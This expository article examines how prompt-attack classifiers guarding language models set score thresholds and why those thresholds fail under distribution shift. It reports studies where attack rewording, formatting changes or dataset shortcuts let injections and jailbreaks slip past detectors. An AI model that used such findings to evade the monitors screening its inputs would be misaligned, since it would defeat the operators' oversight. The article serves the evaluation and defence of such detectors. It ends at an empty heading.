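# Decision thresholds of prompt-attack classifiers under distribution shift

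## What is an operating point, and what does validation data promise about it?

A prompt attack is text meant to make a large language model break its rules or follow instructions it should not follow. A jailbreak is meant to elicit content the model would otherwise refuse to produce, while a prompt injection is meant to replace the developer's instructions with the attacker's. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants instructions in material the model reads as it works, such as an email, a web page or the output of a tool.

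Many operators run a classifier alongside the model to screen for prompt attacks. The classifier scores each text, and a threshold on that score determines whether the system blocks it. Developers usually choose the threshold on validation data, a labelled sample kept out of the classifier's training. The threshold and the quality of the classifier both affect how many attacks the system catches and how many ordinary users it turns away.

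### From text to score to decision

Several released classifiers are small encoders, language models that read a text and output a label instead of more text. Developers fine-tune them on examples of attacks and harmless prompts. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of how such detectors behave when attacks change, uses ProtectAI-v2 and the 86-million-parameter and 22-million-parameter versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. The network produces a raw number, called a logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The score is the probability of the attack class. The study cuts every input at 512 tokens (word fragments), so an attack beyond that point has no effect on the score unless the operator's software splits the text into windows.

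Other detectors use the internal activity of the language model they protect. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) evaluated four of these. The simplest is a linear probe, a logistic regression trained on the model's hidden representations of 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts. Another, GradSafe, compares the gradients a prompt produces with those of known safe and unsafe prompts. Both need reference examples, and changing them can change the scores of all later prompts even if the classifier's design stays the same.

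An operator can also use a general language model as a judge. A written instruction describes what counts as an attack, and the model answers with a rating or with yes or no. The rating can serve as a score, and so can the probability that the model assigns to "yes". If the judge returns only yes or no, there is no threshold to adjust, and the operator can change which inputs are flagged only by rewording the instruction.

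A score need not be a true probability for a threshold to work. It is enough that a higher score means a higher chance of belonging to the class of interest, as Tong, Feng and Li (2016) note in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. Probability calibration is stricter. It requires, for example, that about 80% of texts with a score of 0.8 are attacks. A threshold can keep false alarms at 1% even when the scores are badly wrong as probabilities. Papers in this field use the word "calibration" both for probability calibration and for choosing a threshold, which can cause confusion.

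### Error rates and ranking

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags. The true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of attacks that it flags, and the miss rate is one minus the TPR. A threshold's operating point is the pair of FPR and TPR that it produces on a given distribution of texts. A lower threshold flags everything that a higher one flags and possibly more, so lowering the threshold to catch more attacks either raises the FPR or leaves it unchanged.

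Researchers often summarise a detector with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which plots the operating points at all thresholds. The area equals the probability that a random attack scores above a random harmless text. It measures ranking and involves no threshold, so it can be high even when no usable operating point exists. Suppose that 2% of harmless texts score above every attack and the other 98% score below every attack. The AUROC is 0.98, but any threshold that flags at most 1% of harmless texts lies above all the attacks and catches none of them. Real detectors are rarely so extreme, but Tehabsim and colleagues found attack families with high AUROC and low TPR at strict thresholds, and they recommend AUROC only as a complement to measured operating points.

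### Three rules for choosing a threshold

An operator who mainly worries about annoying users can start from a false-positive budget *a*, the highest FPR they will accept. The developer scores a set of harmless validation texts and places the threshold at the (1 − *a*) quantile of those scores, so that a fraction *a* of them are at or above it. With 200 texts and a budget of 1%, the threshold is the second-highest score. Tehabsim and colleagues use this rule with budgets of 5%, for comparison with earlier evaluations, and 1%, which they consider closer to what deployment requires. *Confidently Wrong* uses the 0.99 quantile, also a budget of 1%. The rule doesn't use attack texts, so the developer measures the TPR afterwards and has to accept the result.

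Another rule picks the threshold with the best F1 on validation data. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged texts that really are attacks. In counts,

F1 = 2tp / (2tp + fp + fn),

with tp for attacks flagged, fp for harmless texts flagged and fn for attacks missed. Harmless texts that pass correctly do not appear in the formula at all. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that when scores are calibrated probabilities, the best threshold is half the best achievable F1, and therefore never above 0.5. The decision about one text then depends on the company it keeps. In their example, an item with a probability of 0.1 counts as positive if nothing in its batch scores higher, but if all the other items in a large batch have a probability of 0.5, the threshold rises to about one third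 and the same item falls below it. They also showed that for a classifier that gives every text the same score, the rule flags everything. A screening tool with that behaviour would block every user. Best F1 also varies with prevalence, the share of all traffic that is attacks, so a threshold tuned on a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts has no special claim on traffic where attacks are rare.

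The cost rule asks for the price of each mistake. If p is the probability that a text is an attack, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm, and passing it has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. Flagging is the cheaper choice when p is at least

p* = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

Elkan (2001) set out this reasoning in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, and Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, give the formula in this simple form, which assumes that correct decisions do no harm. If a missed attack is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.01, so the classifier should flag even some texts that are almost certainly harmless. Elkan gives the example of a bank that rationally declines a large card payment even though the payment is probably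 legitimate.

The formula requires p to be an accurate probability for the current traffic, and p changes with prevalence even if the attacks and harmless texts themselves stay the same (one of the recalibration methods corrects for this). When only the ranking of the scores is reliable, Ling and Sheng describe searching the available labelled data for the threshold that works best instead of using the formula. Operators also have to put a figure on the harm of an attack that gets through, which may be very hard for a model with access to email or payments. This is perhaps one reason why detector evaluations tend to use false-positive budgets.

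### What the budget guarantees

The quantile rule guarantees that the threshold meets its budget, up to sampling error, only if future harmless texts come from the same distribution as the harmless validation texts. The validation texts must also be independent draws from that distribution, and the developer must not have trained the classifier on them.

This guarantee does not cover attacks. A TPR measured on validation attacks applies to later attacks only if they come from the same distribution, and attackers have a strong incentive to write different ones. Even if the distribution stays the same, a TPR of 75% estimated from 100 validation attacks has a standard error of about four percentage points.

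The developer chooses the threshold on the source distribution, and the operator applies it to the target distribution. New attack methods, other users, other languages and software updates can all make the two differ. The FPR measured on target data is the realized FPR, and threshold transfer is the degree to which the threshold keeps its operating point when it moves from source to target. An operator can carry the source threshold over unchanged, which makes it a frozen threshold, or choose it again on a sample of target data and test it on a separate sample, which makes it a reset threshold. Researchers sometimes also report an oracle threshold, the best one they can find using the labels of the test data itself. It serves only as a bound, because no operator could have set it in advance.

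### How large the sampling error is

Even when the data distribution doesn't change, a threshold set from a finite sample misses its FPR budget by some amount. For continuous scores, the distribution of the true FPR is known exactly. Each harmless score corresponds to the share of all harmless texts that score at least as high, and these shares behave like uniform random draws between 0 and 1, whatever the classifier or the distribution of its scores. If the threshold is the k-th highest of n harmless scores, its true FPR is the k-th smallest of n such draws, which has a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) states the same result for coverage, the share of scores at or below the threshold, which equals one minus the FPR.

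The mean of this distribution is k/(n + 1), close to the budget. But a developer sets one threshold from one validation sample, and can tell little from the mean about how far that threshold misses the budget. The table shows the distribution for a budget of 1%.

| Harmless validation texts (n) | Threshold is the k-th highest score | Mean true FPR | 95th percentile of true FPR | Chance that true FPR exceeds 1% |
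|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | k = 2 | 1.0% | 2.4% | 40% |
| 1,000 | k = 10 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 46% |
| 10,000 | k = 100 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 49% |

With 200 texts, one developer in twenty ends up with a threshold that flags more than 2.4% of harmless traffic. Another one in twenty gets a true FPR below 0.2%, but with a threshold so high that it lets more attacks through. Tehabsim and colleagues used a sample of this size when they set one of their thresholds on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. At their 5% budget, the threshold rests on about ten scores instead of two, and the 95th percentile of the true FPR is about 7.7%, a proportionally smaller overrun. Strict budgets need more data because so few validation texts lie near the threshold.

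*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance of the corresponding distribution as a(1 − a)/(n + 2). For a budget of a = 1%, the standard deviation is about 0.7 percentage points with n = 200 texts and 0.1 with n = 10,000, so fifty times as much data reduces it by a factor of about seven.

As the last column of the table shows, more data makes a large overrun unlikely but leaves the chance of some overrun near one half, because the rule targets the budget itself rather than a point safely below it. Tong and colleagues showed this effect in a simulation with 1,000 data sets of 1,000 points each. They chose every threshold so that the measured FPR was at most 5%, but only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true FPR below 5%, and cross-validation did not help.

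Their remedy is to set a tolerance, say 5%, for the chance of exceeding the budget, and then raise the threshold to a higher validation score until the formula gives a chance within that tolerance. The operator loses some detection in exchange. For 10,000 texts and a budget of 1%, the threshold moves only from the 100th-highest score to roughly the 84th. For 200 texts no validation score is high enough, because even the top score leaves a 13% chance that the true FPR exceeds 1%. Supporting the claim "at most 1%, with 95% confidence" takes at least 299 harmless texts. With exactly 299, the threshold is the highest score among them, and the expected FPR is about a third of a percent.

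The law also assumes that no two scores are equal and that the texts are independent. Scores can tie when a product reports them as whole numbers. If many harmless texts share the score at the threshold, flagging texts "at or above" it flags them all, and the FPR can exceed the value the formula gives. Flagging only texts strictly above the threshold tends to produce too few alarms instead. If the texts are not independent, the sampling error is larger than the table shows, because a thousand prompts with many near-copies carry less information than a thousand unrelated ones.

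### Precision and the base rate

A threshold that meets its budget exactly can still produce alarms that are mostly false. Precision depends on both rates and on prevalence, here written π:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

Among a million prompts of which one in 1,000 is an attack, a classifier with a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 1% flags 750 of the 1,000 attacks and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless prompts. Of these 10,740 alarms, 750 are real, so precision is about 7%. Raising the TPR to 100% would lift precision only to about 9%, whereas cutting the FPR to 0.1% would lift it to 43%. If an unlucky validation sample of 200 texts had left the developer with a true FPR of 2.4%, precision would fall to about 3%.

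Axelsson (1999) brought the argument into computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The base-rate fallacy is the tendency to ignore how rare a condition is when interpreting a positive test. Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day, with two intrusions that touch ten records each, so two records in 100,000 belong to an attack. Even a system that detects every intrusion needs an FPR of about 0.001% for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At an FPR of 0.1%, about 2% are genuine. He concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such a system far more than the detection rate does.

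Axelsson's figures were assumptions, as he said himself, and the prevalence of prompt attacks surely differs a great deal between a public chatbot and an internal tool. When the system blocks texts automatically and nobody reads the alarms, false alarms affect the users whose harmless prompts are rejected, rather than staff. Where people review the alarms, Axelsson's worry applies directly. In the journal version of his paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, he drew on studies of operators in power stations and factories, and judged that most of them would have lost faith in a device well before half of its alarms were false.

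### How thresholds reach users

Some software ships with only a default threshold. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard 2* describes a wrapper for Meta's classifier that accepts a text when "benign" is the more probable of the two classes, which means a threshold of 0.5. Under the cost rule, this threshold is right if the probabilities are accurate and the operator considers a missed attack exactly as bad as a false alarm, but few operators would say the two errors are equally bad for their own system. The wrapper also returns the attack probability, so users can set a different threshold.

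A developer can instead release a threshold with the model, as the security company NeuralTrust does with *Prompt Guard OSS Small*. This encoder of about 140 million parameters is intended to detect jailbreaks and direct injections, but not indirect injections. A file in the model's repository stores the threshold as a logit margin (the attack logit minus the harmless logit) of −1.34, and the software flags any prompt whose margin is at least that large. This corresponds to a probability of about 0.207, well below the default of 0.5. NeuralTrust set the threshold to keep the measured FPR on its validation split at or below 1%. It did not choose the threshold by weighing misses against false alarms, although if the scores were accurate probabilities, using this threshold would amount to treating a miss as nearly four times as bad as a false alarm.

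Tong and colleagues demonstrated the weakness of this practice. The model card also doesn't say how many harmless texts are in the split, so a user cannot work out the sampling error. NeuralTrust does state that the 1% applies to the validation distribution and is not guaranteed on production data. In its own tests on the five outside benchmarks for which it reports an FPR, the rate ranges from 9.4% to 83.4%, far higher than sampling error from a validation set of reasonable size could explain. The best of these results also shows how a benchmark can make precision look high. The model has a recall of 80.6%, an FPR of 9.4% and a precision of 89.5% on that benchmark, which implies that about half the texts are attacks. In traffic with one attack per 1,000 prompts, the same operating point would give a precision below 1%.

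Cloudflare, which filters web traffic, lets its customers choose the threshold. Its *Prompt injection detection* assigns each prompt a whole number from 1 to 99, and a low number means a likely attack, the reverse of the usual direction. The customer writes a rule such as "block if the score is below 20". The documentation offers 20, 30 and 50 as conservative, moderate and strict thresholds. Customers can also set different actions at different levels, such as blocking below 20 and challenging the visitor below 40. The documentation doesn't give an FPR for any of these thresholds.

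To find a cut for their own traffic, customers are told to log prompts that score below about 40, read them, lower the cut if they find legitimate prompts, raise it if attacks get through, and start blocking once they are confident. This procedure helpfully uses the same traffic that the threshold will be applied to. It is less useful for finding missed attacks, because a rule that logs scores below 40 does not record an attack that scored 60. A customer who reads only the flagged prompts learns the rule's precision, but to estimate its FPR they also need the number of harmless prompts that passed through in the same period.

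## Why can a fixed threshold fail when the data change?

A fixed threshold keeps its operating point only if the score distributions of harmless texts and attacks both stay the same. Suppose that, before any shift, the scores of harmless texts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of attacks follow one with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. The scores could be logit margins on a convenient scale, but they are not probabilities. A developer who accepts a false-positive rate (FPR) of at most 1% sets the threshold at 2.326, the 99th percentile of the harmless scores. At this threshold, the FPR is 1% and the true-positive rate (TPR) is 75%. The AUROC is 0.983.

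### Four changes and the rates they move

Suppose a new group of customers arrives and harmless scores rise by 0.7. The FPR goes from 1% to 5.2%, while the TPR stays at 75% because it depends only on attacks. Strict thresholds typically show this large an increase after a modest shift because they lie far out in the tail of the harmless scores. If the threshold had allowed an FPR of 20%, the same shift would only about double the false alarms.

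If attackers instead find wording that lowers their scores by 1, the TPR falls from 75% to 37% and the FPR stays at 1%. Users complain about wrongly blocked prompts as often as before, so an operator who relies on complaints gets no warning.

A change in prevalence changes precision but not the TPR or FPR, since each of those rates is a share within one class. When attacks go from one text in 1,000 to one in 100, precision in the example rises from 7% to 43%. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, shows the same effect in the other direction. The precision implied by one fine-tuned detector's operating point falls from 89.3% when one text in ten is an attack to 7.0% when one in 1,000 is. Both figures correspond to a TPR about 75 times the FPR, as in the example, so only the mix of traffic differs.

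Prevalence also moves the threshold that minimises expected cost. For the two normal distributions above, that threshold is

t* = 1.5 + (1/3) × ln[((1 − π) / π) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)].

If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold that minimizes expected harm, t*, is 2.27 when one text in 1,000 is an attack, close to the developer's 2.326. When one text in 100 is an attack, t* falls to 1.5, which gives an FPR of 6.7% and a TPR of 93%. An operator who wants to minimize expected harm should therefore lower the threshold when attacks become more common, even if the error rates at each threshold stay the same.

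The definition of an attack can also change, which can shift every rate even if the texts and their scores stay the same. The repository for *Prompt Guard 86M*, the first version of Meta's classifier, gives a request to recommend one product above all others as its example of an injection. The second version has no separate injection label. Meta's model card *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* defines a prompt as malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful. The product request doesn't try to do this, so it would probably not count as malicious under the new definition.

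Suppose that a new definition reclassifies a fifth of the attacks in the example as harmless, and that these texts score like the other attacks. On a test set with 1,000 texts of each class, 150 of the 200 reclassified texts are flagged and add to the ten existing false alarms, so the FPR rises from 1% to 13%. In traffic with one attack per 1,000 texts, the FPR stays very close to 1% because so few of the harmless texts are reclassified ones. Disputes about labels therefore distort benchmark figures far more than they affect ordinary users.

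Disputes over how to label prompts are common. The benchmark WildGuardTest labels as a jailbreak a request for help translating a historical novel, which tells the model to treat the request as a default mode that overrides all previous requests. *JavelinGuard* (2025) criticises this label and treats the request as benign because its purpose is academic, but Meta's current definition would seem to make it an attack. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) is a developer's evaluation of its own detector on 16 public benchmarks. It searches for prompts that appear in several datasets under conflicting labels, and calls this the most common hidden data-quality problem in merged benchmarks.

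Researchers also disagree about whether injected instructions that ask for something harmless count as attacks. BIPIA, a benchmark of indirect injections in emails, tables and code, contains many of them. *Confidently Wrong* leaves out requests such as recommending a book, because a detector is arguably right to score them low. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), which tests fifteen released detectors and two language-model judges, counts requests for unrelated harmless tasks as attacks. In its breakdown by attack type, one detector trained on BIPIA data catches 93% of these requests at a 1% FPR, the next best catches 39%, and none of the others exceeds 20%. Whether the low catch rates are a serious weakness or mostly correct behaviour depends on whether such requests are defined as attacks.

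### Covariate, label and concept shift

Machine-learning researchers have names for such changes. Let X be a text and Y its label, attack or harmless. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) uses "covariate shift" for a change in the mix of texts, P(X), when the chance that a given text is an attack, P(Y|X), stays the same. In prior probability shift, which others call label shift, the class proportions, P(Y), change while the distribution of texts within each class, P(X|Y), stays the same. Concept shift covers changes in the relation between texts and labels.

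The prevalence change described above is label shift, and a change in the definition of an attack is concept shift. New customers and new attack wording look like covariate shift, since each text keeps its label and only the mix of texts changes. But papers use these terms differently. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) describes a popular taxonomy in which concept shift also includes cases where the class proportions stay fixed and the texts within a class change. New attacks at constant prevalence would fit that description, even if everyone still agrees on what an attack is. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls the same pattern pure covariate shift, provided that P(Y|X) is constant. For deciding whether a threshold will still work on new data, checking whether the scores of harmless texts, attacks, or both have moved is more useful than naming the type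 of shift.

A threshold acts on the score, which the classifier computes from the text. Under label shift, the texts within each class keep their distribution, so their scores do too, and FPR and TPR stay the same for any classifier. Covariate shift does not guarantee this. It keeps P(Y|X) constant when X is the full text, but *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* notes that this generally no longer holds when the information in X is reduced, and a classifier reduces a whole text to one number. If all scores in the example fall by 1, with one attack per 1,000 texts, the chance that a text scoring exactly 2.326 is an attack rises from about 1% to 19%, although no text has changed its label.

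It is often impossible to tell from unlabelled traffic which change has happened. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, label shift and covariate shift cannot be distinguished from the data alone. In the example, the share of flagged texts rises from 1.1% to 5.3% when the scores of harmless texts go up by 0.7. It would rise by the same amount if those scores did not change but one text in 17 were an attack, which would call for a different response.

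### Placement failures and ranking failures

AUROC measures only ranking, so it stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of all the scores, such as subtracting 1 or turning logits into probabilities. But if the threshold is fixed, such a transformation can move scores across it and change the FPR and TPR. If all scores in the example fall by 1, the AUROC is still 0.983, but the FPR drops to 0.04% and the TPR to 37%.

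The table shows the results after each change when the threshold stays fixed at 2.326. The last column gives the TPR after the operator resets the threshold so that the FPR is 1% on ample new data. Precision is calculated for a rate of one attack per 1,000 texts, except in the bottom row, where the rate is one per 100.

| Change | FPR | TPR | AUROC | Precision | TPR after reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
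| None | 1% | 75% | 0.983 | 7% | 75% |
| Harmless scores rise by 0.7 | 5.2% | 75% | 0.948 | 1.4% | 49% |
| Attack scores fall by 1 | 1% | 37% | 0.921 | 3.6% | 37% |
| All scores fall by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 | 46% | 75% |
| Attacks become ten times as common | 1% | 75% | 0.983 | 43% | 75% |

When all scores fall together, the threshold is in the wrong place (a placement failure), but the attacks still rank above the harmless texts as well as before. Lowering the threshold to 1.326 fully restores the original operating point. When only the attack scores fall, the TPR is the same 37%, but the attacks overlap more with the harmless texts (a ranking failure), and no threshold can restore the original operating point. Resetting the threshold gives the same value because the harmless scores haven't moved, and catching 75% of attacks again would require an FPR of 9.2%.

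In many real cases, resetting the threshold solves only part of the problem. After the harmless scores rise by 0.7, raising the threshold brings the false positive rate back to 1%, but the classifier then catches only 49% of attacks.

Precision can be badly misleading when scores shift but the threshold stays fixed. If all scores fall by 1, precision rises from 7% to 46% because false alarms almost vanish, but the system also starts to miss most attacks. A security team that reviews only flagged prompts would see only the improvement in precision.

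Both placement and ranking failures occur in real detectors. Liu found a placement failure in Sheltron, a small detector that receives each text with a label for its source. When Liu labelled the outputs of simulated customer-service tools as "other" instead of as tool results, Sheltron flagged 85.6% of the harmless ones at its default threshold. At a threshold chosen to give a 1% FPR on the same outputs, it still caught 92.3% of the injections. Liu also found a ranking failure in PIGuard, an encoder for detecting injections. At a 1% FPR, PIGuard catches 95.1% of injections on BIPIA but only 2.1% on AgentDojo, which simulates assistants that use tools such as calendars and bank accounts. Liu set a separate threshold for each benchmark, using the same harmless texts as in the test. These are oracle thresholds with respect to false alarms, so poor placement cannot explain the difference.

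A detector with a high AUROC on one test set can still rank prompts poorly on another. The fine-tuned detector in *PIDS-Bench* ranks prompts almost perfectly overall, but the benchmark also includes harmless prompts designed to be hard to tell from attacks. Even with an oracle threshold, the detector wrongly flags at least 15.5% of these harmless prompts when it catches at least half of the attacks.

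### What the scores respond to

A classifier can learn to use any feature that separates the two classes in its training data, even one unrelated to attacking a model. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined this in probes that detect harmful requests from a language model's hidden states. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new texts from their training datasets. A naive Bayes classifier that counted short word sequences scored between 84% and 100% on the same task, which suggests that the datasets differ enough in vocabulary and phrasing that the task requires little understanding.

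Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something innocent while keeping its grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these rewrites. When GPT-4o also rephrased the sentences to remove the typical form of the instructions, the share flagged dropped to 0% to 17% on the two datasets tested. The meaning was harmless in both versions, so the probes must have responded largely to the form. They also reacted to single words, flagging 40% to 80% of safe questions such as how to kill a Python process.

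The same probes did very badly on unfamiliar datasets. One, built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, was 99.4% accurate on familiar data but caught none of the requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts. It also flagged about 10% of the harmless instructions in Dolly. Accuracy at a fixed threshold usually doesn't reveal whether the threshold is in the wrong place or the probe ranks texts badly, but these two results together show a ranking problem. The flagged Dolly instructions scored above every HarmBench request, so raising the threshold to flag fewer of them would still catch no HarmBench requests.

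Liu's results suggest the same for injection detectors. PIGuard's published training data include 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, with the emails, tables or code around the instructions, which probably explains its success on that benchmark. The training data also contain 53 of the 62 attack instructions from another collection, InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. Liu placed all 62 inside the outputs of simulated shop tools. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those with attacks it had not, so training on an attack's text gave no visible advantage in new surroundings.

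Formatting alone can shift a classifier's operating point at a fixed threshold. AgentDojo presents tool outputs as structured records with field names. When Liu removed the field names, PIGuard's FPR at its default threshold of 0.5 fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its TPR stayed at about 74%. But at a 1% FPR, PIGuard caught only 3.0% of the injections after this change, so removing the field names did little to help it rank injections above benign outputs at strict thresholds.

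Validation data may also give very little guidance on where to set the threshold. Goehausen and Sousa divided their merged benchmarks into five random parts and chose a best-F1 threshold for each resulting model. The thresholds ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, yet F1 was between 98.5% and 98.7% every time. They describe the thresholds as tightly clustered, but the results could also mean that few validation texts score between 0.20 and 0.65, so almost any threshold in that range works. If many texts in new traffic score in that range, the choice of threshold, which made little difference in validation, determines whether the system blocks them. Goehausen and Sousa propose a relevant check, finding the threshold that gives the target FPR on each source separately and seeing how widely these thresholds vary.

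### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

Researchers usually estimate performance with cross-validation. In five-fold cross-validation, they split the data at random into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat this until each part has served as the test. If the data come from several datasets, every dataset appears in both training and test. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, they train on all but one dataset, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset.

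Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested linear probes on 18 datasets with 105,000 texts, of which 47% are attacks. Fomin counts plainly harmful requests and attempts to extract a hidden password as attacks, along with jailbreaks and injections. Two password datasets share the same set-up, so Fomin merged them and held out each of the resulting 17 datasets in turn. Six contain only attacks, five contain only harmless texts, and six contain both.

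With Llama 3.1 8B as the underlying model, the AUROC was 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation but 0.912 when Fomin pooled the scores of all the held-out datasets. The AUROC was also lower on the pooled scores for three other models.

| Model | Cross-validation AUROC | Leave-one-dataset-out AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
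| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Individual datasets varied much more than these totals suggest. For six datasets with official test splits, Fomin compared accuracy on the test split after training on the same source with accuracy when the whole dataset was held out of training. Accuracy was 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points lower in the second case. When InjecAgent was held out, 98.9% of its attacks were detected with Llama and none with the smallest Qwen model. Among the harmless datasets, the Llama probe at a threshold of 0.5 flagged 0.4% of Dolly's instructions and 17.4% of the emails in the Enron corpus. In the normal-distribution example, raising the harmless scores by about 1.7 standard deviations would produce the same difference.

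### Dataset shortcuts

This may happen because the probes learn to recognise datasets. If a dataset contains only attacks, any feature that identifies it also predicts the label. Every prompt in Mosscap, the larger password dataset, comes with the same system prompt, with an instruction to guard a secret word. A probe could exploit that system prompt without learning anything about extraction attempts in general.

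Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify which of 18 datasets a text came from. Using features from a sparse autoencoder, it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at once, and researchers hope these are easier to interpret. With the raw activity as input, accuracy was 89.1%.

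To find out whether attack detection depends on such features, Fomin measured how much of a feature's weight survives when a dataset is missing from training. For feature j,

r_j = min over i of (w_j without dataset i / w_j with all datasets).

An r_j near 1 means that the feature's weight is stable whichever dataset is left out. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if r_j is below 0.5, which means that removing at least one of the datasets shrinks its weight by more than half or reverses its sign. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% are shortcuts for Llama and 44% for Gemma. These shares depend on the chosen cut-off. For Llama, the share ranges from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. Some shortcuts look like good attack features by simpler measures. One was much more active on attacks than on harmless texts, but kept only 3% of its weight when one dataset was removed.

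Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the drop in AUROC. Removing the 14 Llama shortcuts changed the average AUROC within the mixed datasets by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carry the same information. Removing the 16 directions in the model's raw activity that best identify datasets lowered overall accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. This suggests that information about the dataset overlaps with information about attacks, so that deleting one damages the other, though Fomin notes that it doesn't prove a causal link.

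Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including removing the dataset directions, training the probe against an adversary that tries to identify the dataset, giving small datasets or rare attack categories more weight, and setting the shortcut features to zero. The best remedy gained 0.7 points. Fomin compares these changes with the 8.4-point gap in AUROC, but they seem to be changes in accuracy at a threshold of 0.5. Accuracy at that threshold could miss an improvement in ranking if the remedy also shifted the scores. Such shifts might partly explain why removing the dataset directions raised detection by 21.4 points on one all-attack dataset and lowered it by 34.4 on another.

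### Does the gap measure ranking or placement?

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but its fall from 0.996 to 0.912 could still come from differences in score scale, because the pooled figure combines scores from 17 separately trained probes. Fomin's dataset sizes imply that only about 2% of all pairs of an attack and a harmless text come from the same dataset. The other 98% compare scores from two different probes, and nothing guarantees that their scales agree.

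Offsets between datasets can lower a pooled AUROC even when the ranking within each dataset is intact. If we take two equal-sized copies of the normal example and add 2 to every score in one of them, the AUROC within each copy is still 0.983, but the pooled AUROC is 0.93. A separate threshold for each copy would restore the full detection rate, so the drop comes from the offset rather than from worse ranking within either copy. In ordinary cross-validation, offsets can also raise the pooled AUROC. A probe that recognises Enron emails can lower all their scores, and one that recognises Mosscap prompts can raise theirs, which improves the pooled ranking even if the probe has learned nothing about attacks.

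*Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) calls it very risky to estimate AUROC by pooling scores from different models, because one model's scores may differ from another's by a constant. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) reports AUROCs consistently below 0.5 on random data, where the correct value is 0.5. Holding out a positive case leaves slightly fewer positives in the training data, so the model gives lower scores in general, including to the held-out case.

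Fomin's design could produce the same effect on a larger scale. Holding out Mosscap reduces the share of attacks in training from 47% to 41%, and holding out Dolly raises it to 52%. But Fomin's probes give both classes equal total weight, which should remove most of this bias. There is also some evidence that pooling is often harmless. *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation* reports that pooled and averaged AUROCs performed similarly in preliminary experiments. Those experiments used ordinary cross-validation, where the parts resemble each other. Whole datasets are more like the laboratory batches in *A strategy to build and validate a prognostic biomarker model*, which differed in their number of events. Pooling predicted survival across those batches biased the AUROC downward.

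The six mixed datasets allow a cleaner test because a single probe scores all the texts in each. Their AUROCs range from 0.655 on BIPIA to 0.994 on SafeGuard. The BIPIA result is a ranking failure, since one probe scored many injections below harmless texts from the same benchmark. For probes on autoencoder features, the average AUROC within the mixed datasets is 0.867, and the pooled AUROC is 0.838. Offsets would make the pooled figure lower, but the two figures also come from slightly different settings and weight the datasets differently.

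Some failures also seem to come from where the threshold is set. The threshold with the best F1, chosen using the test labels, ranges from 0.01 on BIPIA and deepset, a small dataset, to 0.73 on another mixed dataset. Part of this spread comes from F1 itself. About 95% of BIPIA's texts are attacks, so flagging everything already gives an F1 of 0.98, and a threshold near zero does well however good the classifier's scores are. This explanation is weaker for deepset, where 37% of the texts are attacks.

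The eleven datasets with only one class have no AUROC of their own. For example, the Llama probe catches 42.8% of HarmBench at a threshold of 0.5, but HarmBench has no harmless texts to compare against. Harmless texts could be added from another dataset, but the AUROC would then depend on the choice, and would be higher with Dolly than with Enron. Studies of bias in toxicity classifiers offer a partial solution. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) reports the AUROC within each group separately from AUROCs that compare one group with the rest, which reveals shifts between groups. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) shows that a single AUROC over a mixture of groups is unreliable when the groups contain different proportions of positives. Fomin's collection is an extreme case, with proportions from 0% to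 100%.

Fomin's study is therefore strong evidence that cross-validation overstates how well these probes work on new datasets, but much weaker evidence that ranking accounts for the whole 8.4 points.

### Detectors at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9

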